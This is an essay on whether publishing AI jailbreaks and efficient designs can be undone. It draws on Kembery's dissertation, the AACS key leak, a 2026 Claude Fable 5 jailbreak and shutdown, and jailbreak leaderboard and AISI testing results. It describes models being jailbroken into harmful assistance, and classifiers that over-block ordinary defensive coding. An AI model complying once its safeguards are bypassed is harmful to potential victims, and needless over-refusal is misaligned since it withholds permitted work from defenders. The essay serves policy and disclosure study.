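# Irreversible Sharing of AI Jailbreaks and Efficient Model Designs

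## What it means to say that sharing cannot be undone

AI companies try to control how people use their models by training the models to refuse dangerous requests, watching for misuse and, in many cases, keeping the strongest models on their own computers. That control weakens when someone posts a way past a model's protections online, or when a researcher publishes a method that makes an existing model stronger or a design that makes a strong new model cheap to build. Other people then gain a capability they lacked, and a few of them may want to use it to attack a computer network or work on a biological weapon.

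*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Edward Kembery, 2024) argued that publishing information about AI jailbreaks and efficient model designs may be impossible to reverse. It was submitted as a Cambridge master's dissertation in July 2024 and put online that December. Much of policy depends on how widely the claim holds. If it is true without exception, caution is useful only before publication, but if it is true only of some information, or only in some respects, developers and governments can still take useful action afterwards.

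### Models, weights and safeguards

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a design for using them, called the architecture. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its task well. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes the architecture as the code that specifies a model's parts, the connections between them and how the model processes its input. An architecture does nothing until someone pays to train a model with it.

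Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying for training, which is the main expense. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between 1.7 and 3.4 million dollars to train, while renting the hardware to run it cost about four dollars an hour.

Developers therefore must choose who may have a model's weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can change the model, monitor its use or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A person with the weights can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model too, but the provider can inspect the data those customers send, which it can't do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model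 on their own machine.

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from helping people cause harm. It may be extra training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or a safety classifier, which is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks help with only one narrow task, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so it matters much more who has it.

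Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on the developer, such as reporting the model to a government. When Kembery wrote, the reporting threshold in the United States was 10^26 FLOP.

### Kembery's argument

Regulators liked compute for practical reasons. More compute generally makes a better model, so regulators can roughly forecast a model's capability before training finishes. Only a few companies can afford large amounts of it, and it requires buildings full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Kembery calls this way of thinking "Big Compute" and accepts that it has worked well for the largest models.

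Supporters of compute thresholds knew that the measure had gaps. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify models that might be dangerous, but warned in the same passage that good data and new algorithmic ideas can also produce top performance. It also warned that the risk of a model already in use may change as people discover ways to enhance it.

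Kembery focuses on these caveats. If a small model can do what only a huge one could do before, its training run falls below the threshold and its developer has nothing to report. If people learn to strengthen existing models, a safety assessment from the day of release no longer describes what the model can do, and old models that everybody had stopped worrying about become a concern again. He suggests replacing the image of a "frontier" of dangerous models with that of a high water mark, with everything below the surface still potentially in use. If the weights are also public, people can use the model without going through a provider.

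He adds that some models escape oversight because developers release them from another country or fail to report them. Developers may also one day train models on many scattered computers, leaving no single data centre for an inspector to visit. He acknowledged that this kind of training had hardly begun. Akash, a marketplace for spare computing power, offered 85 of the advanced chips then in demand, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. He writes that the whole picture is a set of overlapping hypotheses about the future, and that progress in shrinking models may still hit a ceiling.

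If the hypotheses hold, regulators can see less of what exists and have many more people in many more countries to police. They also face actions that, in his words, "may be non-reversible". A company can restrict access to a hosted model after opening it, but with open weights, he says, quoting Seger and colleagues, "there are no take-backs".

Seger and colleagues had good reasons for that phrase. People who have downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its developer later learns. The developer can fix a flaw and publish a new version, but cannot make anyone install it. Users often neglect even ordinary software updates that protect them. A safety update to an AI model usually takes an ability away from the user, so users with bad intentions are the least likely to want it.

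Kembery extends the claim to publishing "capability keys" online and sharing highly efficient architectures, but he gives this only one sentence, and it needs more support. He is surely right about copying, since a published method may fit on a page, while a model's weights in 2023 usually filled a file of up to 256 gigabytes. But the reasons for worrying about weights do not all carry over. Weights are a finished product, whereas a jailbreak works only against a model that is still vulnerable to it, so others can make it useless by fixing the model. An architecture is useful only to people with the chips, data and skill to train a model, and Seger and colleagues point out that for the most capable models this meant large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups. However, a good architecture does not depend on a flaw that others could repair, so it keeps working for anyone who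 has the resources to use it.

Kembery uses the phrase "capability key" in two ways. In his section on augmented models, it covers strategies for drawing new abilities out of a model without retraining it, including jailbreaks. In his section on information security, jailbreaks are a separate category, and capability keys are information that brings out unexpected abilities without much more compute. His examples there include clever prompting arrangements, fine-tuning data, the weights of dangerous models, and efficient designs for spreading a model over many machines.

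Jailbreaks are worth separating from capability keys because the remedies differ. A provider that learns of a jailbreak will want to block it, but one that learns of a better prompting method will probably build it into the product. In the narrower and more useful sense, a capability key is shareable information that draws more capability from an existing model without training a new one from scratch. This definition excludes jailbreaks. It also excludes weights, which are the model itself, and architectures for new models, although he lists both as keys.

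Kembery also concedes, in a footnote that would have been better in his main text, that some of these risks may have a central solution, such as patching a centrally run model against jailbreaks. He thinks the danger may be irreversible with models that people can download. With this concession, his claim depends on both what somebody shared and which models other people can use it on. A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from Anthropic, later tested the footnote's point.

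### Recall, neutralise, trace

"It cannot be undone" can mean three different things: that nobody can withdraw the copies, that nobody can block their effect while the copies remain, or that nobody knows who has them. The corresponding tests of reversibility are called recall, neutralise and trace. Something can fail one test and pass another. For example, a secret that a million people know may be impossible to recall but worthless by next week. Even a dangerous file with only three copies may be impossible to recover if nobody knows where they went.

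A dispute over film discs shows how the tests can give different results. In 2007, film studios were selling high-definition films on two rival discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, and protected both with an encryption system called AACS. Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, explained at the time how it worked. Every player held secret device keys, from which it could calculate a much larger set of processing keys. Each film had its own title key, and the disc carried several locked copies of it, each of which needed a different processing key to open. The player found a copy it could unlock and used the title key to decrypt the film.

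In February 2007 an internet forum member using the name Arnezami extracted a processing key from a player program and published it. Such a key would normally open only a disc or two, but because of a quirk in how the producers had chosen their keys, this one apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market.

The key sat on a few websites for a couple of months before the body that licensed AACS began sending letters demanding that sites take it down. *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (Princeton CITP, 2007) recounts that thousands of people responded by posting the key on their own sites. Digg, a popular site where users shared and voted on news stories, first removed the references and then gave in to its users. It also posted the key itself, as the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker noted. By early May, according to BetaNews' *AACS LA* (2007), the key was on hundreds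 of thousands of pages, so the attempt to recall it had failed and had multiplied the copies. Princeton CITP thought the strategy was hopeless from the start, because a studio that could not stop people sharing films of more than a gigabyte had no chance of stopping them from sharing a sixteen-byte key.

Michael Ayers, who headed the licensing body's business group, told the BBC that the body was also tracking down the people who had posted the key and might take legal action, BetaNews reported. Even if it had found all of them, it would not have identified the people who had only read the key and written it down.

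Model weights pose the same problem. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers approved case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public. Seger and colleagues suggest putting a unique fingerprint in each copy a developer gives to a selected recipient. The developer might then be able to tell whose copy leaked, but not where the copies went next.

The studios did better at neutralising the published key, but only for new discs and only until the next leak. Schneier (2007) observed in *More AACS Cracking* that the designers of both formats had expected such breaks and had built in ways to recover security for future films. Producers could encrypt new discs so that players needed a different processing key. They could do nothing about the discs already in shops and homes, which the published key would still unlock. By the end of May 2007, at about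 the time the first discs that depended on the replacement key went on sale, somebody had extracted and posted that key too. The contest continued with later keys.

Developers can remove an open-weight model from a website to stop new downloads there, but this does not affect the copies people already have. Kembery mentions GPT4chan, a model that its maker had fine-tuned on racist hate speech, which users downloaded nearly 1,500 times before it was taken down. The provider of a hosted model can replace it for every customer overnight. The same jailbreak can therefore stop working on the hosted model but keep working for years on a downloaded copy.

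The comparison with AACS does not extend to training methods and architectures. A new key could restore AACS's protection for a time, but a cheaper way of training a model does not break a particular protection that could be changed in response. The remaining options are to limit the other things a person needs, especially chips, or to prepare for the harm.

### What it is worth to slow the spread

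Kembery does not conclude that trying to contain information is pointless. He borrows a thought from epidemiology: even a small reduction in how often people pass something on can compound. His example is each person telling one other instead of five. He gives no totals, but they are easy to work out. Start with one person who knows. In each round, everyone who has just learned the secret tells *k* people who have not heard it, and then keeps quiet. After *n* rounds the number who know is

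1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ.

If each person tells five others, 3,906 people know after five rounds (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), compared with six if each person tells only one.

A cut from five to one is not small, despite what he says, but smaller cuts also matter a lot. If each person tells four others, 1,365 people know after five rounds, about a third as many as when each tells five. If each tells two, only 63 know after five rounds, and the total does not pass 3,906, the five-round total for five each, until the eleventh round. If a round takes a day, cutting five to two gives the developer six more days. Kembery values this kind of delay because a head start of days or even hours may let a developer release a patch before anybody does serious harm. The benefit depends on having a patch to release, so six days are very useful to a company repairing a hosted model but much less useful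 when the secret is an efficient architecture, unless somebody uses the time to prepare defences.

The formula overestimates how many people will learn a secret, because people tell friends who already know. A more serious problem is that it assumes the secret passes from person to person. In such a chain, everyone who keeps quiet cuts off all the people who would have heard through them, which is why small changes in *k* have such large effects. Once the secret is in a public post that a search engine can find, people no longer need to hear it from someone else, and the number who know depends on how many look. Even if nine readers out of ten keep it to themselves, their friends can still find the page.

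The people who go looking also matter most, because someone planning to misuse a model will search for a way to do it rather than wait to hear of one. Kembery's own evidence counts against his arithmetic. He reports that it took about two minutes to find a post on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, that described a way round Glaze, a tool that protects artists' work from imitation by AI.

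Slowing transmission can still work while only one company or a small group of researchers knows about a jailbreak or design. It may also work briefly after a post appears, if the site removes it before others copy it. Kembery would like sites to adopt policies for this, but admits that content moderation on large platforms has been contested and ineffective. Acting late can backfire, as it did with the AACS letters. They went out when the key had been public for two months, and they gave thousands of people who had never cared about it a reason to pass it on.

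### Move fast where you can turn back

Kembery concludes that developers and governments should accelerate where actions are reversible, and slow down or even pause where irreversible harm may arise. Some people want to treat a model as safe until it is proven dangerous, others want the reverse, and the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. Kembery proposes asking instead how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it. Someone following this rule might offer generous hosted access to powerful models, even for free, but be cautious about publishing research and capability keys. At the extreme, a funder might decline to pay for a discovery that would be dangerous to publish. He names DiPaCo, a Google DeepMind project on training a model in parts at many separate sites, as research that deserves careful evaluation before it becomes public.

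The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because somebody has to decide in advance which acts are reversible. His example of a reversible act is hosted access. Yet he also notes that developers can fine-tune a small model on the answers of a larger one, and whoever collected those answers keeps them after the provider closes the service. The wording also shifts from reversible *actions* to irreversible *harms*. A provider can withdraw a hosted model within the hour but cannot undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with its help.

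A release that nobody can recall may do very little harm if people could already do the same things with other tools. The important question is then its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what was possible before. Seger and colleagues, drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, ask how likely it is that a would-be attacker would have got the knowledge anyway. Kembery wants estimates of what each kind of access adds for people with good intentions as well as bad, and he concedes that even rough ones would take considerable work.

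Delaying publication keeps a useful method from people who would have used it well. Seger and colleagues think that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly, but they also judge that open release had brought substantial net benefits up to 2023. The defence of caution is that a developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. That difference lasts only until somebody else finds and publishes the same thing.

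## A jailbreak that took a hosted model offline: Claude Fable 5

Kembery conceded in a footnote that a provider might be able to patch a hosted model against a jailbreak. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to patch Claude Fable 5 in this way, and its customers could not use the model for nearly nineteen days.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (software flaws that let an attacker break in). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model to defend important software. It released Fable 5, which had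 stronger safeguards, to the public.

Those safeguards came in layers. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, reviewed past use for signs of misuse, and ran safety classifiers on requests and answers. It deliberately set the classifiers to block too much, so they stopped clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones that either an attacker or a defender might make, and some that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should then get answers only to requests in the margin, which would be of little use to them. SC Media reported at the launch that when Fable 5 declined a cybersecurity task, it could pass the task to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

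Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It added that narrower jailbreaks work against every safeguard in the industry, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

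Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower jailbreak, or at least something the US government took for one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, reportedly took the findings to the company first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked for its opinion.

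On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Fortune (2026) reported a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. According to Nolan, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

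In the same week, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed a separate bypass. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny posted screenshots as evidence that Fable 5 had given useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny also published the model's alleged system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives a model before each conversation. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed the prompt was authentic.

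An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. Schneier (2026) disagreed, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Screenshots cannot settle the disagreement, because they can show that a model answered, but outsiders cannot tell from them which safeguards were running, and only an expert can judge whether an answer would help anyone do harm.

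### The dispute over what the bypass unlocked

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, explained the government's case on X the day after the order. He wrote that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way through the guardrails that separate the public model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. The administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks, Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said the government had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

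His best argument was that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could hardly call a way of operating that weapon "not serious". Newswav's *US Govt’s export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* quotes the post at length. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which is based largely on administration officials, went further and reported that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

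Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take the model down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said in a statement that the government's letter did not explain its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation. Politico also reported that Amodei argued during those calls that the bypass was narrow. Officials may have heard a refusal when Anthropic thought it was explaining that there was little to fix.

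What the bypass unlocked matters more than the argument about the phone calls. If it unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, then for three days any customer who knew the method could use something Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. If it unlocked only abilities within the safety margin, the government had shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users, by the company's count, over abilities that people already had.

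Anthropic supports the second reading with its own tests. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. By those results, the bypass added almost no risk. In *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, CyberScoop likewise found it odd that the government had acted over capabilities that were, "by all accounts", not cutting-edge.

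The comparison is limited, though, because Anthropic describes the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed as minor, relatively simple and previously known. If a weak model can find a flaw, a strong model's finding it too is little evidence of how much stronger that model is. Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing new, but not what an attacker might have obtained by using the same bypass on more difficult software. Anthropic says the technique reached only routine defensive work. It may well be right, but outsiders would need the Amazon report and access to the original safeguards to check.

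There is even less public evidence that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported another, partial bypass of the safeguards from its own testing. SiliconANGLE could not say whether that work had influenced the order.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote on X (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She gave her reasons in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She argued that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that software maintainers need every day, and that a provider cannot withhold this help from attackers without also withholding it from defenders, because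 both need to know about the same flaws. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse at defence.

Moussouris had seen export controls go wrong in this way before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and of technology with both civilian and military uses, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who share details of a vulnerability to get it fixed. She then spent years in the American expert group that renegotiated the wording.

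Moussouris is well qualified, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. The colleagues who joined her in signing an open letter to the Commerce Secretary had not read the paper.

Her claim that there was no jailbreak is also too strong. Anthropic calls the behaviour a "borderline case" that its safeguards were meant to block out of caution. Amazon's researchers got the model to do it anyway, which makes it a jailbreak even if the result was harmless. Her real objection is that the safeguard should never have covered such work.

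### A new filter around the same model

On 26 June the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The order had cut off many defenders, and even the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, had been using the latest Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users around the world.

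Anthropic changed the layer around the model without retraining the model's weights, according to Lacsina in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*. The company trained an improved safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and hands the request to Opus 4.8. All of this happens on the provider's side, so customers cannot decline the update.

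By Anthropic's account the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%, which Anthropic's post does not support, and the gap is larger than it looks. Suppose that the filter misses exactly one attempt in a hundred and that each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who tries a hundred times will then get through at least once with probability

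1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the filter misses only one attempt in a thousand, the probability is about 0.10. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors use of the model, so it may notice someone who keeps trying. The company also says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But the figure describes one known technique and does not measure how the filter performs against a different technique or a variation designed to get around it.

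Since the patch, Fable 5 has passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said in its defence could find the same flaws. If so, the new filter does little to stop someone from finding those particular flaws, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards do. The filter would matter more for difficult software, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic's claim that the finding was trivial therefore weakens any claim that the patch made the world much safer, though the patch did meet the government's demand.

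There is little outside confirmation of how well the safeguards work. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the verdict but attributes it to Anthropic. CAISI does not appear to have published a statement or any test results of its own, so the government has not publicly confirmed the 99% figure.

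The closest thing to official confirmation is a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" but did not say what the analysis had found. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported on the evening of the decision that neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department had detailed the changes. If CAISI also found the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its view supports Anthropic's complaint about the order at least as much as it supports the repair.

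Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it has not said how much more often. Users had complained that the safeguards were too broad before the change. The company promised to refine the classifier over the following weeks, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* described the use of Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks as temporary.

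Moussouris thought her prediction had come true. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to use the public model and accept its false alarms, while attackers can turn to foreign or open-weight models. She was right about the harm to defenders, but if Anthropic's figure is accurate, she was wrong that nobody could fix the behaviour, although she would presumably answer that a change that blocks useful work is not a fix.

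### How much Anthropic could undo

Anthropic first neutralised the jailbreak on 12 June by withdrawing Fable 5, which stopped all use of the model that evening, legitimate or not. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model when Anthropic withdrew it. The classifier, which came more than two weeks later, neutralised the jailbreak with much less disruption to legitimate use. It is unclear how much of that delay was due to engineering and how much to negotiation.

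The shutdown also created the kind of head start that Kembery valued, because nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 while Anthropic worked on the filter. A provider that keeps its model running during a repair doesn't have this protection.

Neither remedy affected other models. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that stronger models are not "a genie that can be crammed back into a bottle". Fable 5 went offline within hours, but if Anthropic's comparison is sound, Kimi K2.7 could still do the same work while it was offline, and no provider can patch the copies people have downloaded.

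This case did not properly test whether a jailbreak can be recalled once it has spread, because Amazon gave its report to a few people and did not post the method online. Anthropic never had to chase copies across the internet as the AACS licensing body had done. However, Anthropic and Moussouris both described the method in outline while arguing that it was harmless, and nobody can withdraw those descriptions now. If the classifier works as Anthropic says, they are of little use against Fable 5, because the filter detects the behaviour whether or not people know the method. The same should be true of a jailbreak published in full, provided that the company learns of it and can build a filter in time. Anthropic also could not take back what users had obtained from Fable 5 during the first three days, including knowledge of any vulnerabilities.

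It is harder to judge how far the technique could be traced. Anthropic's policy is to keep data on customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Records from launch day should therefore have lasted until about 9 July, long enough for the company to search them for the technique in Amazon's report. Such a search could identify accounts that had used the technique, but not people who had only heard of it.

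Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House was concerned that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not say which organisation it was or how it had got in. Nolan, summarising Semafor's reporting, instead wrote that the group was suspected of using the jailbreak that Amazon found. Gaining access to Mythos, the restricted model, is a separate breach from getting past the safeguards of Fable 5, the public one, and a new classifier on Fable 5 would help only with the second. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

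The repair depended on Amazon reporting the jailbreak. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned on the weekend of the shutdown that AI companies might now be less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government, because Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. Anthropic responded by promising the government faster notice of significant jailbreaks, drafting a severity scale with other companies and inviting researchers to report what they find. A private report still gives a provider its best chance to repair a hosted model before many people know how to break it, but the next company to find a flaw may hesitate to report it because this one led to a worldwide shutdown.

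## Jailbreaks posted in public and jailbreaks reported in private

Amazon reported its Fable 5 finding privately, but many people who find jailbreaks post them online. Anyone who looks for a posted jailbreak can find it, including the provider, so the harm it can do depends on how soon the provider notices and blocks it.

### How long posted jailbreaks keep working

For "*Do Anything Now*" (2023), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 131 communities that were sharing them. Five of the prompts got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, to comply about 95% of the time. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for that whole period, since a prompt can stay online after a provider has blocked it.

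Those figures describe the models of 2023. More recently, the non-profit FAR.AI tested how well old public techniques still work (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its researchers gathered more than 60 publicly documented techniques and wrote software to combine them. They then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts on each of four leading models. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

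FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a working jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, and FAR.AI puts the cost for the other two models above $14,200. The attacker didn't need much skill either, since random combinations alone broke Grok 63 times and Gemini 18 times. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone could find the building blocks of some of these attacks with about fifteen minutes of searching.

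Finding none does not prove that there are none. If three in every thousand random combinations worked, a search of 1,000 would still miss all of them with probability

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Working combinations are therefore probably rarer on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's result also covers only previously published techniques.

Even so, it is good evidence against the idea that a posted jailbreak stays dangerous permanently. Those 60 techniques are still in forums and code repositories, yet two developers seem to have made them nearly useless against their own models. Google and SpaceXAI had not done this, although FAR.AI says that other developers already defend against these techniques. A jailbreak that fails against one company's model can still work well on another's, and attackers can choose which model to target.

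### How long it takes to find a new one

People can still invent new jailbreaks after the old ones are blocked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tried to break. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two of these tests, both involving requests for help with biological misuse, on models released six months apart. On the older model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the newer one, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours.

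Part of that difference is the time a published jailbreak saves an attacker. The first attack was quick because someone else had already developed the technique and posted it. The second model had stronger safeguards, and no ready-made public technique would have worked on it. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did.

The fortyfold increase in difficulty cannot be generalized to all models, because biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies said that breaking one model's protections against biological misuse took about five hours, but that breaking the same model's protections against other kinds of harm took only about ten minutes. Using results from a public competition, the institute also found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of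 the variation in how often attacks on models succeeded (R² = 0.097). A more capable model does not resist jailbreaks better unless its developer has worked on its safeguards.

In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how effective the final version was.

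According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Forkast reported that the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Penligent adds that OpenAI reproduced the attacks it was told about and added defences against them.

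OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to search for such jailbreaks automatically, but human experts still found some. That much computing is equivalent to running a single chip for about 80 years.

The seven hours for biological misuse in 2025 and the six hours for cyberattacks in 2026 show that an expert team could still break a leading model within a working day. The two figures should not be read as a trend, because companies defend the two areas differently. FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with these results, because FAR.AI recombined public techniques after OpenAI had released the model, whereas the institute's experts were testing it before release and could invent their own. A jailbroken model also seems to lose little of its ability, since the institute found its answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with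 no safeguards.

### Keeping quiet

A person who finds a jailbreak can also keep it to themselves. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who had posted screenshots of an alleged Fable 5 bypass in June, claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it, though he doubted that publishing it would add any danger.

His doubt is reasonable if attackers could get the same help from a model with weaker safeguards, and FAR.AI's results that month suggest they often could. It is less reasonable if the jailbroken model can do something that no model easier to jailbreak can, since publishing the jailbreak would then give people an ability they lacked. A universal jailbreak of the strongest available model is therefore the most likely to be dangerous.

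Kembery's rule would recommend withholding a jailbreak, because that keeps open the choice to publish it later. But if the finder tells nobody, the provider cannot build a defence against it, and the next person to discover it may use it or post it. Outsiders also have only the finder's word that the jailbreak works. A private report avoids both problems, as long as there is somebody to receive it.

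### Where a finder can report

Security researchers long ago settled on a way to handle such reports for ordinary software. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. They agree on an embargo, usually a few months, during which the researcher says nothing in public while the maker prepares a fix. The researcher may still tell other affected companies in confidence. When the embargo ends, the researcher publishes the finding and gets credit for it. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

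British officials have encouraged AI companies to adopt the same practice. In September 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute proposed principles for programmes that invite reports of safeguard bypasses, with or without payment. The institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presented the work as an adaptation of vulnerability disclosure. The work drew partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to break AI agents, according to Professional Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the two bodies thought the new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help.

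*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A company can therefore accept reports of stolen passwords but have no process for handling a report that its model will explain how to make a weapon.

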